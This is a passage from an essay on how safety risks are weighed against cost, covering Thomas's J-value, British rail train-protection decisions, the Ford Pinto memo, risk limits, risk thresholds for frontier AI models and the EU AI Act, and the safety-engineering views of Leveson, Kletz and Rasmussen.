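Philip Thomas, a British professor of risk management, proposed a method that does not ask people what they would pay. His J-value, where J stands for "judgement", compares what a safety measure costs with the most that people could spend on it without reducing their quality of life. For a small change in risk it can be written as:

J = S × (1 − ε) × X ÷ (G × ΔX)

S is the measure's yearly cost per person protected, and G is average yearly income, taken as national income per head. X is the average remaining life expectancy of the people protected, and ΔX is how much the measure adds to it. ε is risk aversion, which describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people grow richer.

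The formula comes from an index of life quality, G^(1−ε) × X, which rises with both income (G) and life expectancy (X). Paying for safety lowers income and lengthens life, and the two effects cancel out when J equals 1. The measure is worth buying when J is below 1, because the extra life is worth more than the money. When J is above 1, people would be better off keeping the money.

Suppose a measure adds a day and a half (0.004 years) to the lives of people who earn £30,000 a year and have 40 years left. If ε is 0.9, close to the figure Thomas uses for Britain, they should each pay at most £30 a year. A cost of £15 gives a J-value of 0.5, and a cost of £60 gives 2. But if ε is 0.8, the maximum falls to £15 and every J-value doubles, so the method replaces the uncertainty of the surveys with uncertainty about ε.

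The J-value supports spending more to prevent the death of a child than the death of someone aged 80, because saving the child adds more life expectancy. The official British value of preventing a fatality is the same for both.

Thomas has also criticised the official value, partly because it relies on a survey of only 167 people. The London Economic reported a study that called the measure invalid and argued for £8.59 million instead of about £1.8 million. Jones-Lee, Loomes and their colleagues published a rebuttal, and the government has kept its approach. If the higher figure were right, weighing safety and cost evenly would require nearly five times as much spending as it does now. The £300,000 safety system from the earlier example would cost about 1.6 times its benefit instead of 6.7 times. It would still fail an even weighing, but any company using a factor of 2 would have to buy it.

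### Moving America's life-saving money

The best-known attempt to count the lives lost through inconsistent spending is *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), by the researchers Tammy Tengs and John Graham. They collected published estimates for 185 measures, from medical screening to controls on toxic emissions. For each one, they estimated how far the United States had adopted it, what that cost and how many deaths it prevented. The country was spending about $21.4 billion a year on these measures and preventing about 56,700 deaths.

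Tengs and Graham then calculated which combination of measures would prevent the most deaths for the same money. They found that expanding the cheapest measures and dropping the most expensive would have prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the number prevented, and added more than 600,000 years of life.

The calculation covered only the 185 measures with usable estimates, which are not a representative sample of American safety spending. Each estimate also had errors, and picking the measures that look cheapest tends to favor those whose costs are underestimated. The calculation counted prevented deaths but ignored other benefits, such as preventing injuries or keeping a river clean. It also assumed that money could move freely between budgets, but a factory that stops filtering its emissions does not send the savings to a vaccination clinic.

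Some opponents of regulation used the study to claim that environmental rules were killing 60,000 Americans a year. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected that most of the environmental controls in the data had never come into force, so no money had been spent on them that could have saved lives elsewhere.

The study is stronger evidence for using the same factor for every hazard than for using a factor of 1. With a fixed budget, an agency that used a factor of 3 for every hazard would rank measures in the same order as one that used 1, and would buy the same ones. The same budget saves fewer lives when the factor is 2 for one hazard and 10 for another, as it can be under HSE's rules of thumb. Choosing between 1 and 3 for every hazard means deciding how much other spending to give up for safety, which Tengs and Graham did not study.

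### Automatic Train Protection

British railways faced this choice in the 1990s. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) monitors a train continuously and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead. After a collision at Clapham killed 35 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended fitting ATP throughout the network. The rail regulator's history *Signalling system evolution and historical context* notes that ATP would not have prevented that crash. However, drivers passing red signals had caused others.

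British Rail, the state operator, tested ATP on its Great Western and Chiltern lines. By 1994 it knew that the system worked but was poor value for money. Evans puts the cost of fitting the whole network at £482 million over 20 years, and the benefits at £25 million from preventing deaths and injuries and £32 million from preventing damage and disruption. Subtracting the £32 million from the cost, as HSE does with savings, leaves £450 million, which is 18 times the value of the casualties ATP would prevent. With a death then valued at £784,000, this comes to about £14 million per life saved, the figure BBC News (1999) later reported.

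The 8% discount rate made the benefits look smaller than they would today. Without discounting, the benefits would be worth about £51 million if the casualties prevented were spread evenly over the 20 years. But British Rail estimated the total net cash cost at about £759 million, still 15 times as much (Hansard, 1996). ATP failed by a wide margin on either calculation, even with a factor of 10.

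Brian Mawhinney, the Transport Secretary, rejected fitting automatic train protection (ATP) across the national rail network in March 1995. In his statement, printed in Hansard (1995), he said that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The safety regulators had advised him that other investments would probably save more lives for the money. One of these, a device reminding drivers stopped at a red signal not to start again too soon, might deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. He kept the two pilot schemes and accepted that ATP could be worthwhile on some parts of the network, such as new high-speed lines.

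The railway also developed a simpler system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Loops on the track trigger the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. TPWS does not monitor the train between signals. The basic version can stop a train with good enough brakes within the standard safety distance only at speeds up to about 74 miles an hour.

In September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The train had ATP on board, which would have prevented the crash, but it was not in use. Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems* reports that the ordinary warning system was also switched off because of a fault. Southall is poor evidence against the 1995 decision because the railway had already paid for the ATP equipment on that line.

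Thirty-one people died in October 1999 when a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit another head-on. Ministers had already decided in 1998 to require TPWS, and the regulations were signed in the summer before the crash, although people sometimes assume that the crash forced the government to act. TPWS would have prevented Ladbroke Grove, though not Southall.

After the Ladbroke Grove crash, Evans told BBC News that rejecting Automatic Train Protection (ATP) had still been correct. His figures imply that ATP would prevent about three deaths a year, or around 65 over 20 years, counting injuries as fractions of a death. The Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes came close together, but their combined toll of 38 deaths was within what the calculation had allowed for.

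TPWS was supposed to be quick and cheap. By Evans's later estimate, it cost £550 million, more than the original estimate for ATP, which he now thinks was too low. The following table compares both systems with Positive Train Control, the American equivalent of ATP:

| | ATP, Britain | TPWS, Britain | Positive Train Control, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
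| Damage and disruption prevented | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Net cost divided by value of casualties prevented | 18 | 8.6 | 27 |
| Decision | Rejected in 1995 | Required in 1999 | Required in 2008 |

The three analyses use different discount rates and values for a death, so small differences between the ratios mean little. None of the three systems comes close to being justified if safety and cost are weighed evenly, yet governments required two of them. Congress required one after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. British ministers required the other, TPWS, through specific regulations, so they did not have to argue that it was reasonably practicable.

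Evans thinks many decision-makers follow the simpler rule that any accident known to be preventable should be prevented. The rule appeals to people who will be blamed if the accident happens, especially when the victims are passengers who did nothing wrong. He objects that the rule applies regardless of the size of the risk or the cost of removing it.

John Uff and Lord Cullen, who led the inquiries into the two crashes, held a joint inquiry into train protection. Dyer reports that they concluded that cost-benefit analysis is a factor in such decisions but should not be the only one. They found that any future ATP system would cost many times what the analysis could justify, but that there was a consensus in favour of it. They did not judge whether TPWS or its planned European successor passed a cost-benefit test, and left governments to decide whether to spend such large sums on train protection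 instead of other rail or road safety schemes.

The inquiry also heard that the public considers some accidents so abhorrent that the risk must be reduced whatever the cost. This fits the political reaction but not the survey evidence. Jones-Lee, Loomes and their colleagues found that people valued rail and road safety about equally, even after the Ladbroke Grove crash. A minister who follows the political reaction may therefore spend more on safety than the public would support if it knew the cost. But people may also want the railway to show that it takes their safety seriously, and a question about their own chance of dying does not measure that.

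Another criticism is that analysts normally use a single expected value when it is uncertain whether an accident will happen. In *Evaluating train protection systems*, which grew out of work for the joint inquiry, Riddington, Beck and Cowie argued that a different approach would be more effective for rare but catastrophic accidents.

TPWS has worked well. Before it was installed in 2002 and 2003, drivers passing red signals led to a fatal accident a little less than once every two years. At that rate, about four fatal accidents of the kind ATP prevents would have been expected between then and early 2012, but Evans found none. This further weakens the safety case for full ATP, because most of the deaths it could prevent no longer happen. It does not make TPWS good value by the economists' test, because the cost estimate already assumed that TPWS would prevent most such accidents.

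HM Treasury has since become more cautious about such ratios. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says that a project whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs is not automatically poor value for money.

### Whose benefit, whose risk

Weighing safety and cost evenly means adding up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who gain are often not the people at risk. For example, a dam owner might save £110 by leaving a household exposed to a risk valued at £100. Economists usually reply that the owner could pay the household £100 and still be £10 better off, but if the owner never pays, the household bears the risk without compensation.

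Another reply is that over many decisions most people will gain more than they lose. This is plausible for train passengers, who also pay taxes and use the roads, but much less so for a family that lives below the same dam for 40 years. The Treasury treats fairness as a separate question and asks for the distribution of costs and benefits to be acceptable, so it can reject a project even when the total benefits exceed the total costs.

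The surveys also point to a possible answer, because people generally demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. The household might pay £100 to remove the danger but want £200 to accept it. If the household has a right not to be endangered, £200 is the better measure of its loss, and the owner should pay for the repair even when cost and benefit have equal weight. The British values are based on what people would pay to remove a risk, so they may understate the loss to people who have risks imposed on them.

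### What the Ford Pinto memo calculated

Critics also fear that once a company puts a price on a life, it will use that price to justify deaths it could easily have prevented. Their usual example is the Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1977, "Pinto Madness", an article in *Mother Jones*, accused Ford of leaving the tank unchanged because a cost-benefit analysis had shown that letting customers burn would cost less than fixing it.

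Two Ford employees wrote the memo behind this story in 1973, and Ford sent it to the federal road safety regulator to oppose a proposed standard on fuel leaks when a vehicle rolls over. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, roughly a year's sales by all manufacturers in the United States. It did not deal with the Pinto's tank or with rear-end collisions, and it did not estimate what Ford would pay victims who sued.

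In the calculation, meeting the standard would cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million in total, and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit came to $49.5 million. The $200,000 was the regulator's figure and consisted mostly of the victim's lost earnings.

The memo did recommend accepting 180 deaths a year because preventing them cost too much, although the popular story is wrong about the Pinto. An economist today would reject the $200,000 value the memo gave each death, but not its method. Weighing cost and benefit evenly would have favored the standard if the memo had valued a death at about $690,000 or more. That threshold is between $3.5 million and $4 million in 2012 prices, less than half the value the US Department of Transportation used that year. Even at $200,000 per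 death, a disproportion factor of 3 would have required manufacturers to meet the standard, because the cost was 2.8 times the benefit.

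## The view that some risks may not be traded at all

Even if safety has more weight than cost, a large enough saving can justify leaving someone in danger. Some people reject this when the danger is serious. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid thought that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk to those outside it. On this view, people have a claim not to face serious danger for someone else's gain, however large.

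Suppose a dam owner skips a repair costing £100,000 a year and passes the saving on to two million electricity customers, who each pay 5p a year less. Without the repair, the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing the four people who live below it. At £2 million per death prevented, removing that risk is worth £8,000 a year. The repair costs 12.5 times as much, so the owner could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10. Defenders of a limit object to adding up the savings, because no customer gains more than 5p a year, while each of the four people may lose their life. HSE's tolerability limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would rule out the unrepaired dam however many customers shared the saving.

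Nobody can have a claim against every risk, since anyone who drives to work puts other people in some danger. The claim has to be against risk above a certain level, or against risk that someone could have removed. Risk thresholds set such a level, while European product law and a group of Australian engineers use the second standard.

There is also a practical argument for a limit. A company that dislikes the result of a cost-benefit analysis can adjust the cost, the discount rate, the value of preventing a death or the disproportion factor. With a limit, it can dispute only the estimate of the risk, but all the pressure to get a different result then falls on that estimate.

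### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI developers should use such limits. A developer might limit how many percentage points releasing a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

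Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These specify abilities, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that require the developer to add safeguards once a model has them. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only one part of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is, such as who might attack and how.

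Koessler and colleagues distinguish between a threshold that determines a decision and one that only informs it. If the threshold determines the decision, a developer whose estimated risk is too high may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. If the threshold only informs the decision, the developer considers it alongside other factors. Even then, a developer that crosses the threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

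For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds only to inform decisions, mainly by helping developers set capability thresholds. A developer would first choose the acceptable level of risk, then work out how a model could lead to harm, and finally identify the capabilities at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. But the developer could keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its own risk estimates, either because the capabilities bring substantial benefits or because it has good reason to distrust those estimates. For someone who thinks that certain risks may not be traded at all, the first exception defeats the purpose of a limit because it lets benefits justify exceeding it.

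The arguments for risk thresholds apply whether the thresholds determine decisions or only inform them, but they are stronger when the thresholds determine decisions. A developer that has invested heavily in a model has a strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and setting the limit in advance makes this harder. A limit also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the developer can't produce a risk assessment and then ignore it. If regulators express the limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, developers can spend consistently on reducing both. And because a risk threshold doesn't prescribe how to reduce risk, developers can replace old safeguards with better ones.

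The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Another objection is that a general-purpose model has countless effects, many of which its developer cannot foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues accept this and conclude that regulators would have to specify which effects count.

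A threshold also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the weapon and another how much it helps with releasing it. Neither would know whether their answer would take the total over the limit.

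Unreliable estimates are a good reason not to let a risk threshold determine a decision on its own, but not a reason to prefer the gross disproportion test. That test needs the same risk estimates, before and after each measure, and also a value for the harm. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten makes both methods unreliable. A threshold can at least include a safety margin, which Koessler and colleagues think should be larger for severe and irreversible harms.

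### "As far as possible" in European law

European law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, describe a dispute over what this means. The international standard for managing these risks had treated the phrase as similar to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. The European Commission objected in 2010. A later version of the standard explained that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

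Manufacturers may still consider whether a precaution makes the device less useful. The current regulation defines "as far as possible" as reducing risk without worsening the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. An electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to cut tissue, would be safer at a lower power, but the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power so far that the unit no longer works.

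This rule is more plausible than a ban on all trade-offs, and it fits the idea that people have a claim against being endangered for others' gain. Because the patient who faces the risk also receives the benefit, weighing one against the other does not sacrifice the patient to anyone else, as endangering the patient to save the manufacturer money would.

The Commission used the same phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Article 9 applied to high-risk systems, which include those that affect people's access to jobs, education and public services. Developers would have to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and the residual risk would have to be "judged acceptable". But the proposal left out the definition from the medical devices regulation, and with it any mention of the balance between benefits and risks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino could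 not tell why. The omission matters because the benefits and risks of these systems often fall on different people. If an employer uses AI to screen job applications, the employer saves time, while an applicant may miss out on a job because the system made a mistake.

The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, wanted the article to cover only the risks that were most likely to occur and that developers could reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. The European Parliament wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", with help from experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

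The final Act combines Parliament's and the Council's versions. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, developers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", as Parliament wanted, but the article covers only risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information, as the Council wanted. The residual risk must still be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act drops Parliament's "reasonably" from that phrase, along with the mention of experts and stakeholders.

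Taken alone, "technically feasible" leaves no room for cost. But the article covers only risks that developers can reasonably mitigate, and cost may affect which risks those are. Suppose the only way to correct a serious bias in a recruitment system would cost more than the system will ever earn. The correction is technically feasible, so the developer would have to make it, unless it could argue that nobody can reasonably mitigate this risk and that the risk therefore falls outside the article. If that argument succeeded, the developer might not even have to show that the remaining bias was acceptable. This would be a strange result for a rule on residual risk, and a court could well reject it, for instance by reading "reasonably" as excluding only risks that the developer has no practical means of influencing.

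The article also calls for developers to seek an "appropriate balance" when they combine their measures. The final text therefore falls between a pure duty to do everything possible and unrestricted permission to weigh costs. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading it in light of ALARP and the principles of precaution and proportionality.

### What "state of the art" conceals

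Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that the requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" only appears to avoid weighing risk against cost. A developer can always add one more safeguard but must stop somewhere, and the law provides no basis for choosing where. In practice, assessors accept that a medical device's risks are as low as possible if its manufacturer has used "state of the art" measures. The proposed AI Act also required developers to take the state of the art into account.

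The Commission defined the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability" and excluded research that is still experimental. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this close to circular, because it is unclear whether technical standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. For medical devices, the term seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry. The industry reached that practice partly by considering what its members were willing to pay for, so it has already weighed risk reduction against cost, without anyone having to explain or defend the decision.

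AI developers would probably look to the largest technology companies for good practice. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept from AI, in response to competition from OpenAI. If leading companies lower their standards for commercial reasons, the state of the art could fall too. Technical standards bodies may not solve this, because their members come mainly from industry and have little experience of deciding how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

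A ban on considering cost may also lead developers to hide that they are weighing it. After the change to the medical device standard, the organisations that certify devices said they were unsure when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have developers weigh costs openly, and they suggest ALARP as a compromise between the Commission's wording and Parliament's. They favour the gross disproportion test because it gives risk more weight than cost and resolves uncertainty in favour of precaution. They also want regulators to guide the judgement and affected people to contribute to it, because a developer deciding alone will tend to resolve doubts in its own favour. Weighing benefits can also lead to a system being refused even after its developer has done everything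 technically feasible, if the remaining risk is too high for the good it does.

They add that the disproportion factor rises with the risk, which they think suits AI because its worst outcomes are unlikely but very severe. This argument is less convincing, because a factor based only on the yearly risk to an individual could be lowest for those outcomes.

Defenders of fixed requirements can reply that ALARP has the same problem. Most British employers satisfy the law by following good practice, and an injured worker can no more see the weighing behind that practice than a patient can see the weighing behind the state of the art. Where good practice is not enough, ALARP requires the duty holder to do more and to show its reasons, but the same applies under a law that treats the state of the art as only a minimum.

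They can also point out that a single developer can produce a cost-benefit analysis that suits it more easily than it can lower the state of the art. A manufacturer that hides its calculation in a separate document cannot use it to defend itself in public or in court. The evidence from medical devices shows that manufacturers and certifiers found the rule difficult, but not that devices became more dangerous or that patients lost useful ones. Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves accept that "as far as possible" has symbolic force and might discourage developers from resolving doubts in favour of saving money.

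The objection still refutes the claim that the phrase avoids weighing altogether. It is a weaker argument for ALARP, because either rule will depend on industry practice unless someone outside the industry checks that practice.

### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text. Under Commitment 4, a developer must specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether its model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, releasing and using the model.

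According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable must add safeguards and reassess the risk until it is acceptable, or halt deployment. If the model is already on the market, the developer may have to recall it. The developer must also leave a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' own frameworks often omit such margins.

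The Code treats the state of the art differently from the medical device rules. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that uses the best available safeguards therefore still must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, which answers part of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's objection.

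The developer chooses the limit in Commitment 4, though it looks fixed because the wording mentions neither the cost of safeguards nor the benefits of the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the commitment is an improvement because developers must define measurable levels of capability in advance and decide which would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion when a model is ready for release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

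Two developers could still sign the same Code and accept very different risks. The European Commission reports that its AI Office chairs a taskforce that the signatories have set up to apply the Code coherently. This might narrow the differences, but it would not by itself set a common limit.

### Starting from the precautions

The Australian engineer Richard Robinson and his colleagues at the consultancy R2A reject HSE's view that SFAIRP and ALARP mean the same thing. As they describe it, an engineer who follows ALARP estimates the risk, compares it with a target and looks for further precautions if the risk is too high. They would instead have the engineer identify what could kill or seriously injure someone, list every practicable precaution, beginning with those that remove the hazard, and adopt each one unless there is a good reason not to.

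Robinson's argument draws on what happens in court after an accident. The court knows that the accident happened, so an engineer will not persuade it by saying that the event was one in a million. The court will ask what else the company could have done and why it did not do it, and showing that the company met a risk target does not answer either question.

Suppose each of 200 people living near a plant has a 1 in 5 million chance per year of dying in an accident there. This is well below the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The expected number of deaths is 0.00004 a year, so if preventing a death is valued at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £80 a year. If a £50 alarm would remove it for a year, the alarm is worth buying even by the economists' test. A company that stops at the target will not consider the alarm. An engineer using Robinson's method would find it,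 because the engineer lists the precautions before asking whether the risk is low.

British regulators are closer to Robinson's position than the contrast suggests, because the legal duty to reduce risk still applies when risks are broadly acceptable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation also asks operators what more they could do. Robinson's criticism applies more to companies that treat meeting a target as the end of their duty than to the British guidance.

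His approach does not exclude cost either. Australia's model work health and safety law, which most of its states and territories have adopted, requires duty holders to consider the cost of a precaution only after assessing the risk and the available ways of reducing it. They can then reject the precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Going through the precautions one by one also cannot show whether the remaining risk is too high for the activity to go ahead. An engineer still needs some kind of limit to decide that.

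### Making the trade-off when the limit is set

Setting a limit on risk still involves a trade-off between safety and other goals. Regulators often say that no benefit can justify a risk above the limit. Koessler and colleagues interpret this as a rule for people who apply the limit. But the people who set it should always consider benefits, and may accept a higher limit for an activity that does more good.

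Existing limits vary too much to come from a single moral claim. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, though they cover different activities. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators, however, did compare harms and benefits systematically. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

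Whoever sets the limit must also decide what it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. Applying the old limit to ten separate dangers would have allowed a total risk of 300 in a million. An AI developer with a separate limit for each kind of misuse could likewise stay below every limit while the total risk grew. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly accept risks one at a time, with no clear method for judging the total.

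Setting the trade-off in advance still has advantages. A regulator can choose the limit before it knows which company will want an exception, and can consult the people who will bear the risk. Everyone then knows what will stop a project. But a strict limit takes no account of unusual cases. It would stop a model slightly above it even if that model might help to develop a vaccine that saves thousands of people, and allow a model slightly below it that might only write advertisements.

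The consent of the people at risk could justify an exception without reopening the whole calculation. Koessler and colleagues list consent among the possible grounds for accepting a risk. A patient can consent to a dangerous operation, and the four people below the dam could accept payment to stay or to move. Nobody can ask everyone who might die in a pandemic, so for the worst risks from AI, someone has to set the limit on their behalf. Koessler and colleagues think a regulator should set it, since a regulator has more legitimacy than a developer and less to gain from a high limit. Under the Code of Practice, the developer still sets the limit and updates its own framework, so it can make the trade-off again.

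## The view that safety does not compete with an engineer's other goals

A company that applies the gross disproportion test, weighs cost and safety evenly or obeys a fixed limit usually assumes that more safety means less of something else. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects this assumption in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She calls the conflict between safety and other goals a "classic myth" and argues that most organisations cannot stay profitable, or even survive, without safety. She accepts that engineers and managers often experience a conflict, but argues that they usually create it themselves by leaving safety until the design is nearly finished.

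### How late safety work creates a conflict

Leveson cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 80 percent of the decisions most critical to safety during early concept development, when they decide broadly how a system will work. But most hazard analysis methods need a detailed design, so designers make these decisions before safety engineers have finished their analysis.

By the time the results arrive, starting again costs too much. The designers defend their design, and if they lose the argument, they add backup equipment and wider safety margins. These additions increase cost and complexity and may not address the hazard. Anyone who joins the project at this stage will see safety and cost in conflict.

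Leveson's chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* gives the example of the Space Shuttle. NASA decided early on not to include a crew escape system. People proposed one again after the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, but by then there was no cost-effective way to add it.

Starting late can also change the result of the ALARP test. Suppose moving a control room further from a reactor would remove risk worth £100,000. During design, the move costs £50,000, so even a company that gives cost and safety equal weight would make it. Once the building is finished, the move costs £1 million, ten times its benefit, and a company using a disproportion factor of 3 may refuse. Because the company considered the move too late, it has a more dangerous plant that still passes the test. ONR's demand for an adequate safety case before each stage of a project helps to prevent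 this.

Leveson wants engineers to treat safety as a constraint that every acceptable design must satisfy. Her main example is TCAS, a device meant to prevent collisions by warning airline pilots and telling them to climb or descend. One constraint is that it must not interfere with air traffic control on the ground. If avoiding interference were the purpose, the best design would be no device. Because it is a constraint, engineers rule out the designs that interfere and are free to choose the best of the others.

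Identifying constraints early also helps when they conflict. Train doors should open only at a platform, but passengers must be able to escape from a burning train between stations. Engineers who notice this conflict at the start can design the doors to stay closed where there is no platform unless the train has stopped in an emergency. They have fewer options if they notice it after the doors are in production.

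### Removing the hazard instead of guarding against it

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz made a similar argument about chemical plants. In some processes, only a little of the raw material reacts on each pass, and the rest has to be recycled. Kletz points out in *Inherently Safer Plants* that such processes are both inefficient and hazardous, because they keep a large amount of hot liquid under pressure. A plant in Flixborough, England, used a process of this kind with cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and an explosion there in 1974 killed 28 people. The main cause was a badly engineered bypass pipe, but Murphy and Ackroyd note in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that a smaller stock of flammable liquid would have made the disaster much less severe.

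Kletz's principle was "what you don't have, can't leak". An inherently safer design uses less of a dangerous substance, replaces it with a safer one, keeps it in a less dangerous form or removes hazardous equipment. This is more reliable than adding protection. For example, using a material that cannot burn avoids relying on a water spray, which someone or something has to turn on, or on fireproof insulation, which can fall off or be left off after maintenance.

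One of Kletz's examples is Higee, a machine for distillation, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Higee uses compact rotating equipment that holds less liquid than a conventional column, and he says it can halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. A measure that improves safety and saves money passes the ALARP test, whatever the disproportion factor, as well as the economists' test.

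Even so, Kletz found very few Higee units in use, mostly for jobs other than distillation. Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable. Project managers saw a small saving relative to the cost of the whole plant, and a risk of delay. If distillation equipment accounts for £4 million of a £100 million plant, Higee would save £2 million, but a 10% chance of a problem with the new machine that delays production at a cost of £20 million cancels out the saving. Kletz thought the large companies should have bought a unit or two to gain experience, with the company as a whole covering any losses, but many no longer had a central department that could pay for this.

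Managers may also undervalue safety measures because of how people describe them. An article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership reports a study in which managers gave an investment 60% fewer resources when it was presented as avoiding losses than when it was presented as improving performance.

Predictions that a safety measure will reduce production can be wrong. The American workplace safety regulator once tried to stop factories from using power presses that required workers to put their hands under the ram. Manufacturers protested that production would fall, preliminary studies supported this, and the regulator dropped the rule. According to Leveson, one manufacturer later made the change anyway, for humanitarian reasons, and its output rose by 5 to 15 percent.

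These examples show that safety sometimes costs less than people expect, but not how often, because advocates of safer design chose them. Kletz himself called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas", and AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, claims only that inherently safer design leads to simpler and cheaper plants "in many cases".

### What it could mean to say that there is no conflict

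People who deny that safety conflicts with other goals may mean that safe design pays for itself. Evidence about costs and profits can support or refute this claim. Leveson, for example, tells managers that investing in safety brings large returns over the long run.

People who hold this view may instead mean that a system has to be safe to count as working. A train whose doors open at full speed does not work, however punctual and comfortable it is. This would still be true if the door locks never saved as much money as they cost.

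Or they may mean that safety should come first even when it sets back other goals. This is a value judgement, and it matters only if safety sometimes conflicts with those goals. Leveson comes close to this view when she says that a company should tell its staff which goal has priority and support those who choose safety over production.

Leveson's engineering examples do not give safety absolute priority. TCAS also had a cost constraint, which was to use the transponders that aircraft already carried, because airlines would not accept much new hardware. Calling safety a constraint therefore does not settle what to do when it conflicts with another constraint. Leveson also accepts that engineers may keep a hazard they could eliminate if removing it would make other important goals harder to achieve. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on an MIT website about system safety,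 likewise concludes that the problem is ultimately how much risk to accept to achieve goals other than safety.

Engineers also cannot eliminate the chance of a door opening at speed, so even when they treat safety as a constraint, they need a tolerability limit, the gross disproportion test or some other way to decide when to stop reducing the risk.

### How work drifts towards an accident

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose work Leveson builds on, explained how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone choosing danger. His *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes everyday work as moving within three boundaries. Crossing one puts the organisation out of business, crossing another gives staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

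Managers regularly see the costs and push for cheaper ways of working, while staff look for easier ways because they feel the workload every day. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary of safe operation. Safety campaigns counteract them, but the effect fades when the campaigns stop. The boundary is also hard to see, because a plant with several safeguards can lose one without any obvious effect.

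Suppose a chemical plant tests the two relief valves on its pressurised tank every month. During a busy month, a manager postpones the test and nothing goes wrong. Testing less often is easier for the staff and saves money, so after a year they test the valves only every six months. Meanwhile another team, believing both valves are in good order, runs the tank at a higher pressure. Each change looks small to the people who make it. A jammed pump and two stuck valves may then be enough to cause an accident, although the original safety case treated that combination as very unlikely.

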